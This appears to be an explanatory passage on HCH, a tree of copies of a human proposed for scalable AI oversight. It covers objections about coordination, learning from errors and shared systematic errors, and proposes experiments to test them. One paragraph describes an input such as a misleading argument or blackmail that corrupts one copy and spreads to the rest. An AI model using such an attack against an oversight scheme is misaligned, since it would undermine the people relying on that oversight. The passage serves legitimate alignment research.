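John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued that HCH would be much like a giant bureaucracy, and that groups of people have a poor record at splitting up hard problems. HCH's tree structure also makes some kinds of coordination difficult. If people in one branch design a battery and people in another design its case, neither group may learn that the battery will melt the case unless someone above both thinks to ask about heat.

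The usual reply is that HCH lacks much of what makes real bureaucracies bad. The copies want the same things, have no careers to protect, and can all follow one carefully tested set of instructions. Hubinger is also more confident in the aims of such a tree than in its ability. One commenter was less sure about the aims, because human societies also consist of people and often do things that no intelligent person would choose.

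Wei Dai asked how such a tree would learn from its mistakes. Suppose a large group of workers estimates how likely each of a sentence's two possible meanings is, and the customer reports that the translation was wrong. Gradient descent can calculate how much each weight in a neural network contributed to the error and correct them all slightly. In the tree, every worker may have reasoned sensibly from estimates that were a little off. Others could find one clear mistake among two million tasks in 21 steps if they could always tell which half of the remaining work contained it. This search fails when the error is spread over thousands of small judgements, because no single task contains it. Dai thought that debugging a tree might take an even bigger tree.

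Errors can also spread. William Saunders described an input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a form of blackmail, that turns one person in the tree against the task. That person can pass it on in their answers, and since the others are copies, whatever persuaded one will probably persuade the rest. Very short messages would make such an attack harder, but would also limit what the tree can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as one of the problems their protocol leaves unsolved.

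Most of the coordination problems can be overcome with more work, because a tree can assign more people to check how the parts fit together. Shared errors are closer to a limit, since adding copies of the same person will not remove them, though a tree built from several different people might. An experiment could separate the two by giving groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 workers the same problems with known answers, once with copies of a single model and once with a mixture of models. If adding workers stopped helping the groups of copies but kept helping the mixed groups, shared errors would be the likely cause of the plateau. To test Dai's objection, the experimenters could make many small changes to the workers' estimates, tell the group only that its final answer was wrong, and measure how much work it needed to correct the answer.
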